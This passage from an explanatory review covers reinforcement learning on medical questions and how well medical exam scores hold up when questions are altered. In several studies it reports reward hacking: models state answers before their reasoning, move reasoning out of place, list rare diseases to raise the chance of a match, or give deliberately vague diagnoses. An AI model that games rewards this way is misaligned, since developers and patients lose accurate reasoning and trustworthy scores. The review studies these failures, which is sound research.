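Leading developers no longer rely on transfer from mathematics alone. Hu and colleagues point out that open models such as DeepSeek-R1 were already trained on data from several subjects, and Lambert describes how Kimi K3's developers merged several specialist models. A deployed model's good score in medicine may therefore come from training on medical questions, and outsiders usually can't tell how much of that training it had.

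Mixing subjects seems to work well where automatic rewards exist. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on all six of Guru's subjects together, and it matched or beat models trained on each subject alone. Cheng, Huang and colleagues added only 5,000 programming problems to their mathematics set, and Qwen's score after training rose from 23.6% to 30.2% on CodeContests, from 66.1% to 72.1% on ACPBench and from 33.1% to 46.2% on AIME 2024.

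The extra problems did not help with everything. Qwen's score for following instructions fell from 66.2% before any training to 59.6% after mathematics and 56.7% after mathematics and code. A developer who wants a model to follow a hospital's protocol, or to check a diagnosis against a patient's notes, would probably have to train and test those skills directly. Most such work has no answer key, so the developer would need another way to grade the model's answers.

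## What happens when models are trained by reinforcement on medical tasks?

Medical exams are one large source of questions with known answers. Licensing questions are mostly multiple choice, so a program can grade them easily. Several teams have used them for RLVR, and a few have looked at whether the models learned to check their work.

Few of the experiments separate better checking from gains in medical knowledge or answer format, but some comparisons within them help.

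### Zero-RL on exam questions

In February 2025, Microsoft Research made an early attempt to repeat the R1-Zero experiment in medicine. *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, using 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and a response in the wrong format −1. PPO, the training algorithm, compares each attempt with a trained estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average.

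The model's behaviour went through six stages:

1. It ignored the required format and answered briefly.
2. It followed the format but became very wordy.
3. It reasoned concisely, often considering the options one at a time.
4. It announced the answer at the start of its reasoning and then justified it.
5. It moved the reasoning in front of the tag that was supposed to open it.
6. It put the reasoning back in its place and kept it short, though it still took shortcuts on some questions.

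Zhang and colleagues call the fourth and fifth stages reward hacking. Reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve the answer, but it earns the same reward. When they penalised early answers, the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports more success with two other 3-billion-parameter models. Its combined reward made them less likely to answer directly or break the format, while accuracy stayed good.

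On new MedQA questions, the Microsoft model did about as well as a copy fine-tuned on the same questions and answers. On 818 health questions from a different test, MMLU-Pro, it scored about 8 points higher than the copy. But the copy had learned to answer without reasoning, so the gap may only mean that writing some reasoning helps on unfamiliar questions.

Some of the early improvement also came from learning the answer format. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model could already reason but didn't present its answers as required. The training probably added little medical knowledge. For example, one question is about treating a urinary infection in a pregnant woman, and rewarding the model for choosing nitrofurantoin doesn't show it why the other antibiotics are worse.

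They saw no self-checking in the responses, and the reasoning was much shorter than is usual in mathematics. They suggest that multiple-choice medical questions demand less reasoning. The choice of model may also matter, because Kou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models rarely write "wait" after zero-RL on mathematics either. But Gandhi and colleagues did see a Qwen2.5 model of the same size verify its work in Countdown, where it can test an answer by doing the arithmetic. A model can reread a patient's case, but it has no comparable way to test whether it chose the right antibiotic. This may be why self-checking didn't appear.

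### Why a multiple-choice question is a weak teacher

A blind guess on a four-option question is rewarded a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it. If a model guesses on all eight attempts at a question, two guesses are right on average, and GRPO gives each of those two an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would give two well-reasoned answers. About 90% of these groups of eight guesses contain both right and wrong answers, so they change the model. On an AIME problem, which has 1,000 possible answers, eight blind guesses would all be wrong more than 99% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them.

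Blind guesses mostly add noise, which tends to cancel out over many questions. Educated guesses are a bigger problem. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that even complex medical questions often have simple, guessable answers in this format. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats the probability that flawed reasoning ends in the right answer as a mixture:

*q* = λ/*n* + (1 − λ)*s*

Here *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is the model's tendency to prefer the right option even when its reasoning is flawed. If λ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.6, then with four options *q* = 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.425. If the model then learns a check that replaces flawed reasoning with sound reasoning, the check raises the reward in at most 57.5% of cases, because in the other 42.5% the model was already choosing the right option. In mathematics *q* is usually close to zero,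 so nearly every such correction raises the reward.

Adding answer options weakens this effect. With ten options and the same λ and *s*, *q* falls to 0.35, and if the extra wrong answers are tempting enough to lower *s* to 0.4, *q* falls to 0.25. But more options alone may not be enough, since the Microsoft team used a version of MedQA with more than four options per question and its model still took shortcuts.

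Removing the answer options gives models other ways to game the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models had to name the diagnosis themselves. They learned to add rare diseases to their answer for every case to raise the chance of a match, or to give labels so vague that they fitted many diseases. The researchers penalised both. To detect vagueness, they compared each answer with wrong diagnoses closely related to the case, and penalised an answer that matched most of them.

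### More checking, similar scores

In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both self-checking and accuracy in versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that they trained on MedQA. They first trained some versions to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces on about 5,000 of the questions. They used language models to count the verifications, corrections of earlier steps and unsupported claims in each response.

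They also compared GRPO with their own variant, CRPO, which adds rewards for how the model presents its reasoning. A right answer earns 10 points. A response earns up to 1.5 more points for separating intuitive from analytical reasoning and citing that reasoning in its conclusion, and up to 0.5 for staying on task.

| Training | Checks per response, MedQA | Accuracy, MedQA | Checks per response, MedMCQA | Accuracy, MedMCQA |
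|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 42.0% | 0.18 | 46.8% |
| GRPO | 0.92 | 50.4% | 0.17 | 49.9% |
| CRPO | 1.30 | 52.4% | 0.53 | 55.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 1.72 | 51.1% | 0.89 | 48.9% |
| Imitation, then CRPO | 2.02 | 53.1% | 1.28 | 58.1% |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, which the models had not trained on. GRPO alone raised accuracy on both tests while the amount of checking hardly changed. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 before GRPO nearly doubled the checks on MedQA and multiplied them by five on MedMCQA, yet accuracy stayed within about a point of GRPO alone. On a third and harder test, MedXpertQA, checks rose from 0.92 to 1.77 and accuracy was 12.6% both times. The extra checking therefore seems to have come from the example traces, and it did little for the score. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the models that imitated first had only the other half of the questions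 left for reinforcement learning.)

CRPO raised both numbers, which is more encouraging. But a language model could easily mistake a conclusion that cites earlier evidence for a check, and CRPO directly rewards such citations. The counts are also per response, so longer responses have more room for checks. In Kou and colleagues' audit, one AI judge got the direction of change wrong, which is another reason for caution.

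More worryingly, every trained version made more unsupported claims than the original model on all three tests. After GRPO, the count rose from 0.69 to 1.21 per response on MedQA and more than doubled on MedMCQA. As Gu and colleagues emphasise, CRPO led to fewer of these claims than GRPO did. If the counts are right, the models' reasons got worse even though their answers improved.

One example shows that a useful medical check has to do more than look at each option again. The task is to identify the risk factor responsible for lymphoma in a 77-year-old woman who was once treated with radiation for breast cancer. The model trained by imitation and GRPO went through the options and called the radiation "a big risk factor", but then chose the breast cancer itself. It needed to distinguish the disease from its treatment as the cause, which the CRPO version did.

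Liu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling is Not All You Need*, taught self-correction more deliberately. Their method, CORL, begins with about 103,000 worked examples from a stronger model. For the hardest questions, the stronger model revised its reasoning by backtracking, exploring alternatives and correcting its errors. Two rounds of GRPO follow, with rewards only for the right answer and format. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, Fleming-R1-7B, improved at each stage:

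| Stage | Average of nine medical tests | MedQA | JMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 59.9% | 59.2% |
| After imitation | 58.5% | 67.2% | 54.4% |
| After first round of GRPO | 61.2% | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| After second round | 63.4% | 75.1% | 59.6% |

Reinforcement learning supplied 4.9 of the 8 points. A 32-billion-parameter version, which skipped the imitation stage because its base model could already reason at length, gained 2.5 points from reinforcement learning alone. It is unclear how much checking contributed to these gains. The training data included 20,000 questions built from a map of more than 100,000 medical entities, with an emphasis on rare diseases, so the model may simply have learned more medicine. It also practised on questions from MedQA's training set, and it improved far more on MedQA than on JMED.

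Liu and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning behind correct answers. It found a major flaw, such as an invented fact about the patient, in 6.9% of Fleming-R1-7B's correct MedQA answers and 8.4% of its correct MedXpertQA answers. For HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, another medical reasoning model, the figures were 9.2% and 19.8%. Fleming-R1-7B's lower rates are consistent with reinforcement learning improving its reasoning, but the two models differ in many ways. Running the same test on Fleming-R1-7B before and after GRPO would show whether reinforcement learning contributed.

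### Chest X-rays and labelling habits

Much of medicine starts from an image rather than the written description an exam question gives. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, to list the conditions visible in a chest X-ray. They first trained it to imitate 2,000 reasoning traces that Gemini 2.5 had written after being given the correct labels. They then trained it with GRPO on another 1,000 images and called the resulting model ChexReason. The main reward was the overlap between the model's labels and the correct ones. If the model lists oedema and pneumonia and the correct labels are oedema and an enlarged heart, the two lists share one of the three labels listed between them, so the reward is 1/3.

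They tested the model on images from two other sources. CheXpert uses the same 14 labels as the training images, while the NIH collection was labelled by a different method and shares only nine of them. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each condition. F1 combines the share of cases the model finds with the share of its findings that are right. The middle row is the average of the published scores for the nine shared labels.

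| Test | Original MedGemma | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, all 14 labels | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
| CheXpert, nine shared labels | 0.302 | 0.264 | 0.274 |
| NIH, nine shared labels | 0.243 | 0.299 | 0.243 |

GRPO raised the CheXpert score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model adapted to one labelling convention instead of learning to read X-rays better. The middle row supports this, since GRPO barely helped even on CheXpert for the conditions that both tests cover. About two-thirds of the overall CheXpert gain came from one broad label, "lung opacity", whose score had fallen from 0.748 to 0.161 during imitation and then recovered to 0.743. The model had probably relearned when to use the label, since the original could already recognise the condition. After both stages of training, the model was slightly worse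 than the original on CheXpert and no better on NIH.

They also suspect that reinforcement learning in general causes this problem, because a much stronger NVIDIA model trained with GRPO scored 0.755 on CheXpert and only 0.297 on NIH. This evidence is weak without the model's scores from before GRPO. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a related task, extracting labels from written X-ray reports. GRPO added almost nothing on reports like those used in training, but it raised one measure by 1.5 to 2.9 points on NIH reports. The gain was not statistically significant for the 3-billion-parameter model. So GRPO doesn't always make a medical model generalize worse, but a gain on one hospital's data is poor evidence of a gain at another.

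The X-ray study included prompts that asked for checks, but it didn't count how many the model made. Before any training, MedGemma had a macro-F1 of 0.253 when told to scan each region and then verify its findings. It scored 0.270 when asked for a free narrative and 0.218 when asked to take a second look at commonly missed areas.

### Reasoning that leads other models to the same answer

Medical calculations are closer to mathematics, because the model has to pick the right formula, find the numbers in a patient's notes and compute a value. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on MedCalc-Bench, a set of such problems. They then took each model's reasoning, removed any stated answer, and gave it to five other models as if it were their own. This tests whether the reasoning is useful to a reader, which the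 original model's score doesn't measure.

| Model | Own accuracy | Other models' accuracy with its reasoning | Agreement between other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 11% | 30% | 11% |
| The same model after GRPO | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| The same model after GRPO | 45% | 44% | 46% |

With no reasoning, the five other models averaged 29%. Llama's reasoning therefore lowered their scores slightly before training and raised them a lot afterwards. Format can't explain this change, because the other models wrote the final answers. Llama must have learned something about the problems, such as which formula to use.

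The DeepSeek model's reasoning was no more useful than an empty page, before or after training. After training, however, the other models agreed far more often. They were right only 29% of the time, so at least 10 of the 39 points of agreement must have been on wrong answers. A hospital that asked a second model to review the first one's reasoning could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

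*CARE* (2026) uses a similar test during training. It keeps an attempt by the model only if the model can reach the same decision again from the written rationale alone, and it reports that fewer correct answers came with inconsistent reasoning. The test should discourage rationales that have nothing to do with the answer. But the DeepSeek result shows that reasoning can reliably lead to the wrong answer, which a test based on agreement would not detect.

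### A verifier that can look things up

If a model's own checks are limited by its knowledge, one remedy is to give the checker access to medical literature. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a verifier, called Med-TIV. The default version is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that judges whether another model's reasoning contains an error. Before deciding, it can search about 24 million passages from research abstracts and textbooks any number of times.

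They trained it on 20,000 examples, half right and half wrong, and rewarded verdicts that matched the labels. In use, a second model writes up to 32 answers to each question, Med-TIV discards those it judges faulty, and the most common remaining answer wins. These are the MedQA results:

| Model writing the answers | One answer | Majority vote | Majority vote after Med-TIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
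| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

Voting accounts for 5.4 points of Qwen2.5-7B's headline gain of 14.3, and the verifier adds the other 8.9. The verifier adds only 1.4 points for AlphaMed and 0.7 for the larger Qwen model, and all three models end up near 75%. This may be because the verifier mainly contributes its own medical knowledge. The Llama model it was built from scores 70.9% on MedQA by itself, ten points above Qwen2.5-7B but slightly below the other two. A verifier with more medical knowledge than the model it checks can catch many errors by working out the answer itself, but it loses this advantage when the other model has as much knowledge.

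Retrieval contributed little. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-7B reached 69.6% with a verifier that couldn't search and 70.5% with one that could. Zhang and colleagues credit most of the improvement to reinforcement learning, but their baseline in that comparison was Qwen2.5-7B with no verifier. Separating the effect of training from what Llama already knew would require a test with the untrained Llama model as verifier.

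Their main example fits the same explanation. A man with bladder cancer loses some of his hearing after chemotherapy, and the question is how the responsible drug works. The model's answer attributed the hearing loss to taxanes, a class of drugs. The verifier first identified cisplatin, from memory, as the usual treatment for this cancer. It then searched for cisplatin's side effects, confirmed that they include hearing damage, and rejected the answer. The search therefore supported a correction that began with the verifier's memory. Retrieval might matter more for recent guidelines or rare conditions, but licensing exams mostly avoid these, and the passages may not cover them well.

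### Asking before acting

Exam questions give a model all the facts it needs, but doctors usually have to find the facts themselves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning teaches models to ask for missing information before they act.

They built three simulated tasks: reviewing a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a blood thinner. The model, again MedGemma-4B, starts with an incomplete case. It can ask about one finding at a time, such as whether a symptom is present, and must eventually choose an action. The outcome reward is

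*R* = *U* − 0.03*n*

where *U* is the value of the chosen action for the patient's true condition and *n* is the number of questions. Because the researchers know all the probabilities in the simulation, they can calculate the best possible strategy exactly.

Their alternative adds a bonus for reducing uncertainty. After each answer, the simulation updates the probabilities of the patient's possible conditions, and the bonus is λ times the fall in entropy. If an answer moves the odds of an emergency from 50:50 to 90:10, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With λ = 0.2, the question earns about 0.07, more than twice its cost. These are the results for chest and abdominal pain, averaged over three training runs for each type of reward:

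| | Average outcome reward | Moderate cases with a near-optimal attempt | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.285 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With uncertainty bonus | 0.313 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Best possible strategy | – | – | 3.9 |

The middle column, a measure similar to pass@12, gives the share of 35 moderately serious cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible reward. With the outcome reward alone, the model scored higher and asked fewer questions. In one emergency, the best strategy was to gather four findings and start emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. The model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17. Emergencies were rare in the simulation, so this habit lowered the average reward only slightly.

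The bonus helped, but the model still asked far fewer questions than it should have. One reason may be that Murphy and Saenz add up the bonuses over the whole conversation instead of crediting each question separately. The falls in entropy then sum to the difference between the starting and final uncertainty, and GRPO applies that total to every question alike, including the useless ones. The formula can also penalize questions that reveal a possible emergency. If a finding raises the probability of one from 5% to 50%, uncertainty goes up and the bonus for that question is negative, even though such a finding should change a doctor's plan.

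The right size of bonus also varied by task. On the blood-thinner task, the best strategy was to ask about 2.8 questions. The model asked 1.2 with a bonus of λ = 0.03, 2.7 with λ = 0.1, and 4.1 with λ = 0.2. A developer working with real patients wouldn't have a known best strategy to compare against when choosing the bonus.

Reinforcement learning could also undo good behavior that a model had already learned. On the prescription task, the researchers first trained the model on examples of careful information gathering, after which its average reward in high-risk cases was 0.195. GRPO then reduced this to 0.032 with the outcome reward and 0.043 with the bonus. The average over all cases rose from 0.318 to above 0.41 with either reward, so it didn't show the decline in high-risk cases.

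These high-risk results come from seven cases and one training run per method, and the pain task had only two high-risk cases in its main test. The simulated patients also answer every question with a truthful yes or no. But a further experiment with 14 high-risk cases was consistent with these results. When the researchers removed all emergencies from the example conversations, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30% of the emergencies, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts. Further training with the bonus made its worst mistakes less common, but the share of high-risk cases with at least one near-optimal attempt fell from 100% to 14%.

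## Do medical exam scores survive altered and uncertain questions?

Language models now do very well on medical exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four reasoning models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models in September 2026. On MedQA, the best model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 94.7%, and even the weakest beat the human passing score of 60%.

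A model can reach a right answer by reasoning about the patient, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training. The score is the same in each case. Researchers tell these cases apart by changing the questions so that recognition and memory no longer help.

### Getting a question right without reasoning

Most exam questions need little reasoning. In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort questions from 11 medical benchmarks, and it classified only 32.8% as needing several steps of reasoning. One recall question asks which test to run on corneal scrapings from a patient with suspected rabies. One reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor, and the model has to connect his wheezing, sweating and narrowed pupils with pesticide poisoning to choose a treatment.

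Models do worse on the reasoning questions than on the recall questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 77.0% on recall and 68.9% on reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% and 64.3%. However, the classifier sorted the questions only roughly. It agreed with expert labels 81% of the time, and a rule that only counted the words in the question agreed 72% of the time. Part of the gap may be because long questions are harder.

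The answer options can also give the answer away. In *ReMedQA* (2026), Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues hid the questions and showed three models only the four options. The models typically picked the right one 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. High scores are inflated by less than this gap, because the clues only help with questions the model can't otherwise answer. For example, a model that knew 82% of the answers would score about 90% if it got 45% of the rest from such clues, and 86.5% if it guessed the rest at random.

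Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether models had memorised questions by showing them the answer options and asking them to write the missing question. The strongest models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time, but their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct. Memorised questions therefore probably explain little of their scores. The test is imperfect, because a distinctive set of options can reveal the topic, and a model might remember an answer without reproducing the question.

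### When the right answer is missing

A more demanding test replaces the right answer with "none of the other answers". PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* gives the example of a newborn whose foot turns inwards. The condition usually goes away on its own, so the original answer was "Reassurance".

Suppose the remaining options are an X-ray, a brace and a plaster cast. A model that checks its answer should work out that the baby needs no treatment, test each option against the case, reject all three and choose "none of the other answers". A model that relies on what usually appears alongside crooked feet will probably choose the brace or the cast.

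Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to 100 MedQA questions. They kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was now correct, and tested six models on the original and changed versions in March and April 2025.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92.6% | 83.8% |
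| o3-mini (reasoning) | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The two reasoning models' scores fell much less than those of the other four, which lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's errors still rose from 5 to 11, and o3-mini's from 3 to 14. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 3 to 19 points. The models also differ in many ways besides their reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

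Bedi and colleagues are too strict when they argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions. In an ordinary question, the model only has to pick the option that looks best, but in the altered one, it has to reject every wrong option. If it rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, independently, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. A careful doctor would probably lose some points too, but the study didn't test any doctors.

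ReMedQA repeated this change on a much larger scale with newer models. Cocchieri and colleagues took about 3,150 questions from three sources and gave each model seven versions of every question. The versions included the original, one with relabelled options, one without options and one with "none of the provided options" in place of the right answer.

| Model | Right answer replaced | Range over the other six versions |
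|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 81% to 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 82% to 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 82% to 89% |
| MedGemma-4B | 6% | 41% to 70% |

The first three are reasoning models from 2025. Cocchieri and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at low reasoning effort to save money, which may have limited how thoroughly the models could check each option. MedGemma-4B, which Berger and colleagues trained on X-rays, almost never chose "none of the provided options".

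Cocchieri and colleagues stress that GPT-5-mini answered all seven versions correctly for only 58% of questions. Its score on the worst version was 64%, and the share of questions it got right in all seven can't be higher than that. Nearly all of the apparent unreliability therefore comes from the change made in that version, and relabelling or reordering the options did little harm.

### Reluctance to reject, or bad questions?

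In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to three sets of questions and tested 17 models, the newest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The hardest set came from the Clinical Challenges in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which are based on complex real cases. When the options were three wrong answers and "none of the above", GPT-5.2 correctly chose "none of the above" about half the time, and GPT-4o did so 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose the last option in only 25% of cases when it read "I don't know" instead, and in 20% when it read "I need assistance".

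Guo and colleagues call the gap between finding a right answer and rejecting wrong ones a "humility deficit", and believe that models actively avoid abstaining. This seems right for some models, which chose "none of the above" less often than random guessing would have. The effect of the wording is harder to interpret. If a model has worked out the diagnosis but can't find it in the list, "I don't know" isn't quite true, though choosing a wrong diagnosis is still worse.

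They also found it counter-intuitive that models rejected all the options less often as the number of wrong options grew, but this follows from the earlier arithmetic. A model that rejects each wrong option 80% of the time will reject both of two wrong options 64% of the time and all of three 51% of the time, even if it has no bias against abstaining.

The altered questions may also be flawed. Removing the best answer may make the second-best acceptable, especially if the question asks for the most appropriate next step. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of their 100 altered questions after a clinician reviewed them, but they don't say why the clinician rejected the rest. ReMedQA's main text describes no such check. If a third of its altered questions had a defensible second answer, a perfect model might score well below 100%, and GPT-5-mini's 64% would be much less alarming.

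Guo and colleagues ran every model with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On average, step-by-step reasoning changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than one point on two of the question sets and lowered it by 2.0 points on the third. But it raised the rate of correctly choosing "none of the above" by 8.5, 4.0 and 2.4 points. This improvement was small compared with the size of the problem. Still, writing out the reasoning helped models reject wrong answers more than it helped them find right ones, as we would expect if some of that reasoning is checking.

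### Taking the options away

A doctor with a real patient has no list of answers to choose from. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare each free-text answer with the recorded one. The 14 models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model got worse. Accuracy fell most for the two versions of MedGemma, the only specialized medical models in the group.

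These are the most recent results of this kind. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from 2026, so the failure persists in at least some current models. The test did not include any Claude or Gemini models.

Part of the drop may come from the questions, however, because many exam questions make little sense without their options, such as one that asks which of several statements is false. Cocchieri and colleagues removed questions that depended on their options, including more than a quarter of those from MedMCQA, and reworded the rest. GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash then all scored above 80% without options. Cocchieri and colleagues also graded more leniently, since a second judge could accept a valid answer that matched none of the original options.

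The two studies used different models, and Nananukul and Kejriwal's average includes several small ones. But the studies' results differ enough to suggest that strong models depend less on seeing the options than the 31-point drop implies.

### Questions designed to punish habit

Experienced problem-solvers sometimes apply a familiar method even when it doesn't fit, which psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions written to provoke this effect.

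In one question, a patient who was born without a brain takes blood thinners and has become less alert. A doctor would normally worry about bleeding in the brain and order a scan, but that bleeding is impossible here, so the right choice is to gather more information. The questions require only knowledge that medical students learn early, so a wrong answer should reflect inflexible thinking more than missing facts.

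Kim and colleagues tested models from around the end of 2024. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, significantly higher than any model. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely higher than DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model, so its extra training in reasoning seems to have helped little here.

In one of the stranger errors, nobody could measure a patient's blood pressure in the usual way because of an amputation, and o1 recommended taking it again on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. The model had followed the normally sound advice to recheck a doubtful reading and invented a way to do it, so a habit of verification led to the wrong answer.

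*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same group, tested newer models at their highest reasoning effort on the same 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. The scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast weren't significantly different from the physicians' 66%. GPT-5.1 got the blood pressure question right by ignoring the unreliable reading and basing treatment on the patient's condition.

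This overturns the earlier finding that even the best models do worse than physicians on such questions, but it doesn't show that the models do better. The human average comes from the same five people as before and has a 95% interval of 55% to 75%. They had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each. The questions are public, and Shidara and colleagues don't report testing whether newer models had seen them in training.

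A general habit of caution could also explain some of the improvement. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information, and the design suggests that this is often the right answer. A model that has learned to choose this option whenever it appears would avoid many of the traps without detecting them. Questions in which delay is a mistake would help separate caution from flexible thinking.

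Shidara and colleagues emphasize 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% of these, while the physicians averaged 36%. But the questions were chosen because the physicians did badly on them, so the physicians' average was bound to be low. A fairer comparison would use one group of physicians to pick the questions and another to answer them.

### Repeating a wrong answer

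Both mARC studies measured confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age between attempts by up to 10 days, which makes no medical difference. If 12 of the 15 answers agree, the model's confidence in that answer is 80%. The models in the first study were overconfident, especially the smaller ones. They tended to repeat the same answer far more consistently than their accuracy justified.

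Kim and colleagues connect this with a 2025 *Nature Communications* study by Griot and colleagues on metacognition (awareness of one's own limits). According to Kim and colleagues, the study found a large mismatch between how confident models were and how often they were right about medicine.

Calibration generally improved in the newer models. But Claude 4.1 Opus was still reliably wrong on a quarter of the 20 questions that most physicians missed, getting each of those right in at most 4 of 15 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 had been reliably wrong on 40%. Taking the most common of several answers can't fix these errors.

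### Recovering from a wrong first guess

Doctors often start with an impression that turns out to be wrong. To test whether models can recover from one, Thapa and colleagues began the model's response with words such as "Hmm, I think the answer is", a wrong option and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. They tried three wordings, each with a different wrong option, and averaged the results over all the benchmarks.

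| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after a wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.2% | 58.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| MedReason-8B | 50.4% | 24.4% |

Giving a model a wrong start is close to a direct test of self-correction, because it sets *a* to zero in the accuracy formula. The final accuracy is then *hr*, the share of wrong answers that the model both notices and repairs. MedReason-8B, a small medical model that had learned by imitating worked examples, lost half its accuracy. In 86% of its failures, it repeated the wrong answer it had been given. In most cases, models lost a larger share of their accuracy on reasoning questions than on recall questions.

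o4-mini appears immune, but its test may have been easier. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders write into its models' private reasoning, so o4-mini could probably read the suggestion and then think the question through from the beginning. With the open models, the wrong guess could become the start of their own reasoning.

The test also measures only whether models reject wrong answers. Because the suggested answer is always wrong, a model can do well by rejecting every suggestion, which also leaves it fewer options to choose from. Starting some responses with the right answer would show how often models abandon it, the *fb* in the formula.

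### Does reinforcement learning help models recover?

Thapa and colleagues think it does. Their best evidence is HuatuoGPT-o1-8B. The version trained only by imitation lost 37% of its accuracy after a wrong start, while the version that also had reinforcement learning lost 15%. Their own training experiments with Llama-3.1-8B are less encouraging:

| Training | Normal accuracy | After a wrong start | Share of accuracy lost |
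|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 29.3% | 34% |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces | 56.1% | 45.3% | 19% |
| The same, then imitation on harder questions | 56.8% | 41.5% | 27% |
| The same, then GRPO on harder questions | 58.8% | 47.2% | 20% |
| GRPO alone | 54.3% | 37.3% | 31% |

In the fourth row, GRPO started from a model that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, while in the fifth it started from the original Llama and used the questions from both stages. GRPO raised accuracy in both cases, but a wrong start still reduced accuracy by almost as large a share as it had before GRPO. Most of the improvement in recovery came from imitating DeepSeek-R1, whose long traces probably contain many examples of changing approach.

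Further imitation training on 7,627 harder questions made recovery worse, but GRPO on the same questions did not. So reinforcement learning may be better at preserving the ability to recover than at creating it. Kou and colleagues' test with planted arithmetic errors also gave mixed results when reinforcement learning followed imitation.

Directly teaching models to recover from a wrong start worked better than either. Thapa and colleagues added a wrong guess to the beginning of a quarter of the example traces, which then continued to the right answer. After this training, Llama lost 4.9% of its accuracy when given a wrong start, down from 19.3%, and a small Qwen model improved just as much. Accuracy on ordinary questions also rose slightly.

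This is promising because the change takes few resources and needs no new medical knowledge. However, the training used the same kind of doubtful opening as the test, and the first guess was always wrong. The models may have learned only to distrust any answer that follows "Hmm, I think", which wouldn't help them catch a mistake made halfway through a diagnosis and stated without doubt.

### How far should new information change a judgement?

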